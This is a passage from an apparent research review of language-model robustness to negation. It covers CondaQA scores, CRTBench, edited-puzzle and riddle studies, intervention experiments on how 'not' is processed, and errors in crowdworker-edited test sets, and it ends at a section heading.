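Some of the models from 2022 did so badly that they seem to have learned little from the passages. Fully fine-tuned BERT-large had an accuracy of 46.3%, below the 47.8% from answering "no" every time. RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 54.1% and got 13.6% of groups right. A UnifiedQA-v2 model that saw the question and the negation cue but not the passage had a higher accuracy than both, at 56.8%, and got 14.9% of groups right.

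When Rezaei and Blanco trained RoBERTa-large on the same data in 2024, it reached 64.9% accuracy and 29.6% consistency, more than double the consistency Ravichander and colleagues had reported. Rezaei and Blanco attributed the difference to longer training. They trained until the model stopped improving, after eighteen passes through the training data, while Ravichander and colleagues had stopped after ten.

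This matters for judging the methods that researchers have since tested on CondaQA. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters.

| Training or input | Year | Accuracy | All four passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes through the data | 2022 | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| Longer training | 2024 | 64.9 | 29.6 |
| Negated sentence repeated in the input | 2024 | 65.2 | 31.1 |
| Affirmative rewording added to the input | 2024 | 67.1 | 31.4 |
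| Practice at predicting whether the next sentence is negated | 2025 | 67.3 | 33.5 |
| Practice at recognizing the true next sentence | 2025 | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| Both kinds of practice | 2025 | 68.3 | 34.8 |
| Practice at predicting negating prefixes and suffixes | 2026 | 68.0 | 33.4 |

Rezaei and Blanco's own method restates the negated sentence without a negation and adds the restatement to the model's input. For example, if a passage says an island became "completely uninhabited", the model also receives a sentence saying the island became "vacant". A separate language model writes the restatements, so the method needs no human help with new questions.

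In a sample of 100 rewordings, 23 still contained a negation and only 64 preserved the meaning of the original. One changed "unpopular central government" to "central government". The rewordings still raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. A second paraphrasing model preserved the meaning in 83 of 100 cases but left more negations in, and it raised accuracy slightly less, to 66.4%.

The added sentence may help only by marking which part of a long passage matters. To test this, Rezaei and Blanco added a copy of the negated sentence instead. Accuracy rose only to 65.2%, so they ruled the explanation out. The consistency scores, which count only groups answered entirely correctly, support that conclusion less clearly. The copy raised consistency from 29.6% to 31.1%, almost as much as the affirmative rewording, which raised it to 31.4%.

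*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* trains the model on two extra tasks before training it on CondaQA. In the first, the model reads a sentence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. A negation is fairly likely after a sentence about a weather report that promised sunny skies, for example. In the second, the model reads two sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. Simple rules create the false continuations by adding a negation to a real sentence or removing one. For example, "It didn't display any images" makes sense after "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" does not.

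These training tasks need no manual labeling, and their rules cover only "not", "n't" and "never", but they still improved results on a test with more than 200 negation cues. After training on both tasks, RoBERTa-large reached 68.3% accuracy and 34.8% consistency, and its score on scope pairs rose from 41.4% to 47.0%.

The smaller RoBERTa-base improved much more, from 2.4% of groups right to 17.6% at best. Without the practice, its accuracy was 48.2% and its scores on all three kinds of pair were within about three points of those for always answering "no", so it had probably learned to do little else. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra practice making the later training work at all, rather than from a better understanding of negation.

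Tan and Blanco's *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (September 2026) uses the first exercise with a much wider range of cues. They collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia and compared training on single words, longer phrases and affixes such as "un-". Training on affixes worked best on CondaQA, raising RoBERTa-large's score from 54.1% to 68.0%.

Most of this rise probably has nothing to do with negation. It is measured from 54.1%, the low score from 2022, and compared with Rezaei and Blanco's 64.9% the gain is only about three points. In Tan and Blanco's control experiment, ordinary next-sentence training on sentences without negation was enough to bring RoBERTa-large to 63.9%. They describe such training as harmful, but it harmed only the other three models in the experiment. Affixes also had only a small advantage over other cues for RoBERTa-large when each set had six cues with equally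 many examples. The model scored 66.4% with affixes, 66.1% with single words and 65.8% with phrases.

Tan and Blanco also tested two small Llama models without training them on CondaQA. Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of 58.9% and a consistency of 14.8%, which made it more accurate but slightly less consistent than InstructGPT had been without examples in 2022. Extra training on affixes raised these scores to only 59.6% and 15.3%, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The 1B version got 2.1% of groups right, and its scores were again close to those of a program that always answers "no".

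The 3B Llama's accuracy was 59.5% on the most common quarter of the cues and 54.6% on the rarest quarter. Practice with affixes lowered its accuracy on the rarest quarter to 53.3%, perhaps because those cues hardly occur in the practice data.

Nobody appears to have published CondaQA scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The later studies used small models because they are cheap to train and run. The 39-point gap in consistency between people and the best model therefore dates from 2022, and there is no good reason to think it still holds for today's best models.

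### Strong models on logic questions

Other tests from 2026 include strong models and score them on whole groups, but none uses passages edited by crowdworkers. The closest in subject is CRTBench, which checks whether models answer equivalent logic questions consistently (Gu and Chen, 2026, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*).

Each of CRTBench's 350 question families has an original and four reformulations. One original gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The double-negation version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Another version puts the question in the passive voice, and the last asks whether the ground is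 *not* wet. The correct answer is "no" for the last version and "yes" for all the others.

Gu and Chen tested the models in April 2026. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" without being shown examples, and some ran with a setting that makes the model reason at length before answering. The last two columns each show how often a model got both the original and that column's reformulation right.

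| Model | Original question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

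GPT-5.4-mini got nearly every original question right but only 60.3% of families. If it had been equally accurate on the reformulations and its errors had fallen at random, it would have got about 95% of families right, so the reformulations were clearly harder for it. Putting a question in the passive voice made little difference, with 98.7% of those pairs right, so the difficulty came from the logical changes.

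Half of GPT-5.4's failures involved nested negation, in which one negation sits inside another. The model got every question right in 50% of the nested-negation families. One example asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The answer is yes, but another version adds a third negation, which makes the answer no.

Reasoning at length raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation from 50% to 94%. But on questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), its score fell from 92% to 20%, so its overall score stayed at 86.6%. Without reasoning, it answered "cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions. With reasoning, it gave this answer 119 times, and it never matched the gold answer.

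Gu and Chen interpret these answers as too cautious about valid inferences. Some of the caution may be justified if the questions include inferences from "all" to "some". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't imply that a white unicorn exists. A reader who applies this convention could reasonably answer "cannot be determined", much as a careful reader of CondaQA can sometimes defend "don't know". When Gu and Chen left out the quantifier families, GPT-5.4 got 97.7% of families right with reasoning and 85.7% without it.

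A prompt that only asked for step-by-step thinking barely changed the scores. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 60.3% to 61.7%. InstructGPT had gained 7 points of consistency on CondaQA from a similar prompt, but that prompt also contained worked examples.

The errors also differ from those on CondaQA, where models in 2022 did worst when an edit changed the answer. On CRTBench, GPT-5.4 got 98.6% of pairs right when the reformulation simply negated the question, which normally reverses the answer. It had more trouble with contrapositives and double negations, which leave the answer unchanged. A "not" added to a short question is easy to notice, whereas a CondaQA edit may replace one clause in a 130-word passage and require the reader to work out what follows from it.

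The two tests also differ in how they were written. Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates and checked the answers themselves, without independent labellers. They mainly changed the wording of a logic problem, while CondaQA's workers changed the facts in a passage and kept the question the same. Few people would write a sentence with three stacked negations, so GPT-5.4's score of 50% on nested negation is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions about a Wikipedia article.

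### A solved test and a test of easy questions

Yadav and Bhardwaj's dataset has 163 pairs of Hinglish sentences, in which a slur may be an attack or part of a sentence that condemns such attacks. A leading language model got every pair right. The best of their simple classifiers got 71% of the pairs right, and another reached 82% on the 72 pairs that contain a slur.

The perfect score is less informative than it looks because the tested model also helped write the test. Yadav and Bhardwaj withheld the labels and call the result an optimistic ceiling. They supply a program for testing other models but did not run it. All 416 sentences come from 40 templates, and the model labelled the templates, so it made far fewer than 416 separate judgements. CondaQA's 36 workers wrote new text for each passage, so their edits are harder to reduce to a few patterns.

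The result shows that a strong model can get every pair right when the contrast is clear and the sentences are short. It is little evidence of how a model would score on edits that leave the answer open to dispute. Even in this set, the model marked three of the 40 templates as borderline, including two in which a sentence reports a slur without condemning it.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, has the most recent scores, from November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and some include pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families, each with a starting question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

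The five best models scored 96–98%, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in Gu and Chen's experiment, scored highest.

Much of this drop again comes from the stricter scoring, because a small error rate adds up when every answer has to be right. A model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get all four answers right about 89% of the time. The leading models averaged 85.8%, which is only slightly lower, so the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* don't seem to have been much harder for them than the original questions. On CRTBench, by contrast, GPT-5.4-mini's family score was about 34 points below what its accuracy on the original questions would predict.

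Weaker models were much less dependable. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

A model can fully understand the question about the mugs, including its "not", and still miscount the mugs. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The variants also serve a different purpose from CondaQA's edits. Kelly and colleagues wanted related questions of the same kind, so a variant may show different objects and need a new count. A scope edit in CondaQA keeps the question and most of the passage but changes a fact on which the answer depends.

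## Whether a correct change of answer shows that the model used the decisive words

The makers of contrast sets want to know whether a model's answer depends on the words that decide the question. The argument from group scores to that conclusion has three premises:

1. The versions of a passage differ only in the decisive wording.
2. The gold answer changes because of that difference.
3. A model that ignored the wording would give every version the same answer, so it could not get the whole group right.

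If all three hold, a fully correct group is evidence that the model used the decisive wording, and a failed group is evidence that it did not.

Here, a model "used" the decisive words if it would have answered differently had those words been different. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, not about its attention weights, the numbers that set how much information a language model carries from one word to another as it processes a text. A model could put a large weight on "not" and still give the same answer without it. It could also depend on "not" but put almost no weight on it when producing the answer, because the word has already changed what the model computed for the words around it. Group scores are based only on answers, so they can support the claim about behaviour but provide little information about the weights.

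### Testing the premises

The third premise is the safest. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, only a difference in the input can change its answer. The main exception is that people often run language models with some randomness, so an answer can change by chance. Asking the same question several times controls for this.

The second premise is false for groups in which all four passages have the same gold answer, and a model can pass these while ignoring every edit. But such groups make up at most about a quarter of the total, and the best model passed 42.2% of all groups, so it must have changed its answer correctly in at least one group in six.

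The first premise is the weakest for passages that crowdworkers rewrote, because many of their edits changed more than the decisive words. If two versions differ in five places and the model changes its answer, at least one of the five differences caused the change. To find out which, one would have to undo the differences one at a time and ask the question again, but CondaQA doesn't include these intermediate versions.

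Even a single changed detail can lead a model to the right answer for a bad reason. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered a well-known puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The answer is no, and the proof depends on a quantity that no meeting can change. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the answer is obviously yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and every pair turns maroon.

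OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, correctly answered yes to the altered puzzle. It worked through the proof for the original, found that the unchanging quantity no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was therefore possible. That doesn't follow, because a state can be unreachable for some other reason. The model did use the decisive number, so the behavioural claim holds, but its correct answer did not show that its reasoning was sound.

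### A reader that answers "no" at every negation cue

A reader could follow the crude rule from the Disraeli example and answer "no" whenever the edited sentence contains a negation cue and "yes" otherwise. One test of this rule is the invented sentence about the store and the park, where the question is whether the man could have bought milk at the store.

| Version | Sentence | Gold answer | Reader's answer |
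|---|---|---|---|
| Original | He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park. | No | No |
| Paraphrase that keeps a cue | He went to the park but not the store. | No | No |
| Paraphrase without a cue | He skipped the store and went to the park. | No | Yes |
| Scope edit | He went to the store but not the park. | Yes | No |
| Affirmative edit | He went to the store and the park. | Yes | Yes |

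The scope edit exposes this reader because it changes the gold answer but keeps the cue. The affirmative edit also changes the answer but doesn't expose the reader. A paraphrase exposes it only if the worker happened to remove the cue.

Rezaei and Blanco's counts of negation cues give an estimate of how well such a reader could do on CondaQA. A cue remains in 97.7% of scope edits, so the reader would answer "no" to both versions in nearly every scope pair. It could get both right only if the gold answer stayed the same (29.4% of questions) or the cue disappeared (2.3%), so its ceiling is about 32%. On affirmative pairs the ceiling is about 79%, because 56.4% of those edits remove the cue and a further 22.3% of the answers stay the same.

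The scope score is therefore the relevant one. The best model of 2022 got 55.7% of scope pairs right, too many for a reader of this kind. InstructGPT without examples got 29.9%, which doesn't rule one out, because a model that Ravichander and colleagues trained on only the question and the negation cue got 29.2%.

A slightly cleverer reader could answer "no" only when the cue is right next to a word from the question. If the question is whether the man went to the store, this reader gets every version right, including the affirmative one. It's hard to say that it ignores the decisive words, because the cue's position is a rough guide to its scope. But the rule fails on other questions, such as whether a first-time drug offender might go to jail when such offenders "rarely serve jail time". Telling a crude rule from a good one takes a wide range of questions, because both can give the same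 answers within one group.

### How much a high score should count

Gardner and colleagues wrote that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure can show that a model's boundary between answers is in the wrong place, but a success can't confirm that the boundary is right, because the model might still get an untested nearby version wrong.

They describe the score as an upper bound on how well the model's boundary matches the correct one. Adding a fifth version to a group can turn a pass into a failure, but not the reverse. If the best model passed 42.2% of CondaQA's groups, it would be right about *every* nearby passage for at most 42.2% of them, and probably far fewer.

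Gardner and colleagues tried to keep this bound tight by starting from ordinary test items and not training models on contrast sets. CondaQA includes training items of the same kind, but a model that had not trained on them did almost as well as the best one. Patterns learned from the workers' edits are therefore unlikely to explain much of the score.

The inability to confirm a correct boundary is not special to contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. And a result that proves nothing can still be good evidence. How good depends on how often the rival explanations would produce it:

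odds after = odds before × (chance of the result for a careful reader) / (chance of the result for the rival).

A scope pair helps distinguish a careful reader from a cue reader, because people got 86.5% of scope pairs right and the cue reader would get at most about 32%. One correct pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a careful reader by at least 2.7. Five correct pairs multiply them by about 150 if the pairs are independent, though CondaQA's pairs are not quite independent because 36 people wrote all of them. One failed pair lowers the odds by a factor of about five, so failure is stronger evidence than success. A single failure still isn't conclusive, because careful people also fail about one pair in seven.

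The calculation works only against shortcuts whose scores someone can estimate. If an unknown shortcut gives the same answers as a careful reader on every item in the test, the ratio is 1, and getting more groups right is no evidence against that shortcut. A high score should therefore raise confidence more when the test's makers have thought of many shortcuts and written edits that defeat them, as scope edits defeat the cue reader.

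The best model of 2022 scored 55.7%, far from the scores of both the cue reader and people, so the question of whether it "uses negation" has no single answer.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A model can interpret the decisive words correctly and still fail the group. It may lack the commonsense knowledge that connects the passage to the question, lose track of a long question, or have trouble with the answer format.

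As with the Pesci question, the rest of the group helps to narrow this down. A model that answers correctly for the original passage can evidently handle a question of that length and format, and probably has the necessary common sense. If it also answers correctly for the paraphrase, a rewritten sentence alone doesn't make it fail, so when it fails on the scope edit, the changed facts are the most likely cause. Ravichander and colleagues' figures of 63.2% and 91.0% for scope edits include part of this check, because they cover only questions that the model got right for the original.

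This filter doesn't always catch a model that tends to answer "no". "No" is the gold answer to almost half the test questions, so such a model will get many originals right without any common sense. It will usually get their paraphrases right too, because a paraphrase normally has the same answer as the original.

The edited passage can also require a different inference. If an edit says that Roman doctors knew about bloodletting from a vein, a model must still infer whether they regularly performed it, and could get this wrong without misreading the passage. The gold answer to the edited version could also be wrong.

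The effect of the answer format can be surprisingly large. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models trivia questions with a supporting text, once in plain form and once negated. When they asked Mistral 7B who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, it answered "Jimi Hendrix". It gave the same answer when they asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar there. They call this "negation blindness" and measure it as

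(questions where the model gives the correct answer to the plain version and repeats it for the negated one) / (all questions).

The denominator includes every question, even those the model got wrong in plain form, so a model that knows less can get a better score. ChatGPT, for instance, scored 43.0% when it answered freely. It answered 89.3% of the plain questions correctly, and of the ones it got right, it repeated its answer 48% of the time.

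The table gives the percentage for each format. Lower is better.

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30.9 | 36.0 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 | 34.0 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

Mistral was more than twice as "blind" with multiple choice as with free answers, although the facts were the same. In one multiple-choice item, the question is which team did not win the first Super Bowl, and the options are the two teams, a player and the stadium. Llama and Mistral both chose the winners, the Green Bay Packers. Choosing at random among the four options would avoid the original answer about 75% of the time. Llama answered only about 31% of the negated multiple-choice questions correctly and Mistral about 33%, so something was drawing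 both models to the original answer.

The odd notation in the yes-or-no questions may have caused some of the errors. To ask whether anyone other than MC Hammer had a hit with "U Can't Touch This", Kim and colleagues wrote "{not MC Hammer}" in place of the name. Llama and Claude replied that yes, MC Hammer did. They may have missed the negation or failed to interpret the braces.

More reasoning helped a good deal. After Kim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reason at length, its score on free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4% (lower is better). When asked which player was not sent off in a football match, the original model named the player who was. The trained model began by looking for that player too, but partway through its reasoning it took the "not" into account and switched. OpenAI's o1 scored 35.1%, compared with ChatGPT's 43.0%. These are all old models, but the results suggest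 that some failures came from answering too quickly.

### Memory of the original

The models that Kim and colleagues tested repeated their answers more often when the answer was a well-known person or thing. This suggests another rival explanation, that the model has memorized the usual answer and gives it regardless of the text.

Famous puzzles are a good way to study this because their solutions are widely available online. Malek and colleagues collected 97 of them and made small edits by hand that left each one trivially easy. Models did worse on the easy versions. To check whether the models couldn't solve easy problems of that kind, the researchers also retold 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. For example, they replaced chameleons that change colour with football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models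 they tested.

| Model | Famous puzzles (97) | Altered puzzles (97) | Altered puzzles (64) | Altered and retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the retold versions than on the altered puzzles that still resembled the originals. GPT-4o gained 19 points, or about twelve puzzles, which is hard to explain unless the familiar wording had misled it. o3 gained about three puzzles, which could be chance. Four people also read the models' solutions and looked for steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such steps in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1's answer was wrong and its solution was nearly the same as the original one.

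In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, where they often reproduced a solution that no longer fitted.

A model can detect the decisive words and still give the familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model considered this reading, rejected it as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci answer. On a contrast set, this failure would look the same as failing to detect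 the words.

The problem persisted in 2026, at least for models that answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about each version ten times. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones.

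They also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the altered riddles were just badly written, memory of the originals should not have mattered. The models did react somewhat to the edits, since they looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to real riddles and 49.7% of those to altered ones.

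The same explanation may apply to CondaQA, because most language models have seen Wikipedia in training and the workers' edits often contradict it. A model that remembers that Joe Pesci was little known before *Raging Bull* can answer correctly on the original passage from memory, then fail when the edited passage makes him famous. The paraphrases don't help detect this, because they state the same facts as the originals. InstructGPT did much worse on scope and affirmative edits than on originals and paraphrases, but either reliance on memory or trouble with negation could explain that result. Retelling the passages with invented names would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for the puzzles, but Ravichander and colleagues did not do this.

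A model that fails because it answers from memory has still not based its answer on the passage, so the conclusion about its behaviour holds. But this failure doesn't show that the model doesn't understand negation.

### What happens inside the model when it repeats its answer

Memory of real facts can't be the whole explanation, because models also repeat their answers to questions about invented people. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing tests, producing 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is a correct answer. A program checked that each pair differed only in the negation, so these questions meet the first premise much better than CondaQA's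 passages do.

The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. The table gives this percentage for four of the models, first across all the tests each model took and then for three individual tests.

| Model | All tests | Real facts (PopQA) | Invented families (PhantomWiki) | Invented world (SynthWorlds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 57.1 |
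| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 44.7 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 56.7 | 73.2 | 67.8 |

In the two tests about invented people, a model must find the answer in the text supplied with the question. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself more often on these tests than on questions about real facts.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is surprising if negation only requires identifying the answer to exclude, since a model confident that Madrid is the capital has already done that. According to Yoon and colleagues, a negation weakens the model's support for the original answer and strengthens a few favourite alternatives of the right kind, such as "Paris" for a capital. If the original answer has a lot of support, the weakening may not be enough to change the model's answer.

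To test this explanation, they intervened in the computations of open models. In the first experiment, they replaced the information that passes from one group of words to another in the negated question with the corresponding information from the plain question. If this moves the model back towards "Madrid", that route carries part of the effect of the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, the direct route from the negation to the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, had an effect of only 1.3%. The route from the negation to words like "the capital of" had an effect of 15.1%, and the route from those words to the end of the prompt had an effect of 21.9%.

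The word "not" therefore works mostly by changing what the model computes for other words. This is a good reason to be careful with attention weights, since "not" can have a large indirect effect even when its own weight is small. Kim and colleagues found in a few examples that the weight on "not" was largest in the answer format with the least negation blindness and smallest in the one with the most. This is suggestive, but it's weak evidence with so few examples.

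In a second experiment, Yoon and colleagues calculated the average change that a negation makes to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They then subtracted this average from the model's state on negated questions for which it had successfully changed its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, this brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, which is much more direct evidence than a group score that the model's success depended on the negation. The effect varied between models. At the layer used for comparison, the subtraction raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and made practically no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

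The third experiment covered 606 negated questions on which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer. The researchers tried to strengthen the processes that had worked in the successful cases. Blocking the information that five attention heads (components that move information between words) took from words like "Spain" lowered the share of repeated answers only from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the effect of the negation on 256 neurons lowered it to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Interfering with randomly chosen components made little difference. In many of the failures, then, the model was responding to the negation, but too weakly to change the answer.

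More than half of the answers still didn't change, so weak suppression only partly explains the failures. Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the components they had identified supported the original answer more in failures than in successes, as the link with confidence might suggest. They found no sign of this in any of the four models.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, offer a different explanation of why models respond too weakly to a negation. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong ending. The models preferred the right ending for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but only 45% to 58% of those with one. Yet adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs. For example, a model might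 favour "bird" by twenty to one without the negation and by three to one with it, so it would still answer "bird".

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to the network's later layers, which push the model back towards words that usually go with the topic. When they stopped those layers from drawing on earlier words in the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences. Blocking later layers could hardly have helped if the models had not encoded the negation.

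The two explanations differ on whether the model's handling of negation is too weak in itself or is outweighed by a separate shortcut. Under either explanation, a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model ignored the negation. For failures, the argument from group scores therefore supports only the conclusion that the decisive words had too little effect to change the answer.

Yoon and colleagues also show that a model can learn to change its answers without getting better at working out what to exclude. They trained Gemma 3 12B to give a different answer of the right kind whenever a question contained a negation. On questions like those in training, it then changed its answer 96.8% of the time. But within each kind of question, a single answer made up about 92% of its replies. When that answer was the one to exclude, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before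 the training. Another training method got the model to change its answer every time, but 57% of the new answers were the wrong kind.

This trick would not work so well on CondaQA, where a changed answer has to be the correct one for the new passage. Yoon and colleagues' questions are also short and rather unnatural. Few people would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and someone asked this might reasonably take the "not" for a typo and answer "Madrid". The paper doesn't report how people answered, so it is hard to know how much of the 37% to 71% would carry over to a Wikipedia passage where the negation makes sense.

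## Errors, traces and gaps in edited test sets

Crowdworkers sometimes fail to make the edit the task asks for. CondaQA's failure rate is unknown because its verifiers checked the answers and not the edits, but there is a rate for *CEBaB*, a set of edited restaurant reviews from the same year. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and gave workers a goal for each edit, such as describing the food as bad or removing any mention of it, while keeping everything else about the meal the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

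Workers wrote 12,790 edited reviews for Abraham and colleagues, whose published documentation for the data lists pay of 25 cents per edit. For each text, five other workers then labeled the food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or not mentioned. At least three of the five chose the editor's intended label in 99% of the edits, so roughly 130 edits failed.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), a much higher share of edits had failed, 89 of 529 (17%), but Klein had deliberately included every failed food or service edit from the development and test portions. Judging by their published sizes, those portions contain about 2,800 edits, so the true rate there is at least 3%. That is still more than 1%, probably because the two studies define failure differently. Klein counts edits that left the label unchanged, while Abraham and colleagues count edits that missed their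 goal. If most readers already found a review negative about the food, an edit that makes the food bad meets its goal but leaves the label unchanged.

An edit that fails to change the answer does little harm if someone checks the label afterwards. The item then tests whether a model keeps its answer, not whether it changes it as intended. If the dataset instead uses the intended label as the gold answer, that answer is wrong. CondaQA avoids this in its test portion, where a failed scope edit would lower the share of changed answers but would not make a gold answer wrong.

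Edits that change the intended label can also change other things. Klein used two language models to check 210 CEBaB edits that had reversed the label for food and left the label for service unchanged. One model classified 22% of them as making some other major change of meaning, and the other classified 32% that way. Neither model found any such change in edits that only swapped neutral words for synonyms. Many of the CEBaB edits were also large. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything changed), their sizes cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

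### Traces of editing

Even a successful edit can be detectable from its style. If crowdworkers' sentences sound different from Wikipedia's, a model might recognize an edited passage and adjust its answer without interpreting the edit. Ravichander and colleagues trained a small BERT model to identify the type of edit from the passage alone. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common type.

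| Passages to tell apart | BERT | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original and all three edits | 34.4 | 25.7 |
| Original and paraphrase edit | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Original and scope edit | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Original and affirmative edit | 63.3 | 50.7 |

BERT could hardly distinguish paraphrase and scope edits from originals. It did better on affirmative edits, as Ravichander and colleagues expected, because a missing negation cue often identifies them.

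The low scores may partly reflect a weak classifier. It learned from fewer than 2,000 passages, and a larger BERT did worse on CondaQA's questions than a program that always answers "no". A current model would probably recognize more of the edits. But recognizing an edit does little by itself to help a model answer the questions, since knowing the type of edit hardly helped the question-only baseline.

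The second test used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text in order and gives each next word a probability *p*. For *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and clumsy or unusual writing raises it. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/75 would have a perplexity of 75. On CondaQA's test portion, OpenAI's first GPT model had an average perplexity of 74.4 for the original passages, 74.9 for paraphrase edits, 75.6 for scope edits and 76.1 for affirmative edits. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that the edited passages are about as natural as the originals, so clumsy writing can't explain why models do worse on them.

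These averages understate the difference, because workers mostly rewrote one sentence of about 28 words in a passage of about 131. If the whole rise for affirmative edits came from that sentence, its perplexity would be about 11% higher than the original sentence's, compared with 2% for the passage. This is still a small difference, and some of it may come from content, since a sentence that contradicts known facts will have higher perplexity even if it is well written.

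The low word overlap between CondaQA's questions and passages is weak evidence about the effects of editing, because all versions of a passage have the same question and most of the same text.

Individual workers may also leave traces in their edits. In CEBaB, the same worker could edit reviews in both the training and test portions. Abraham and colleagues checked whether knowing who wrote an edit helped predict its label, and found almost no difference. Ravichander and colleagues report no such check for CondaQA's 36 workers.

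### When edits cancel a shortcut

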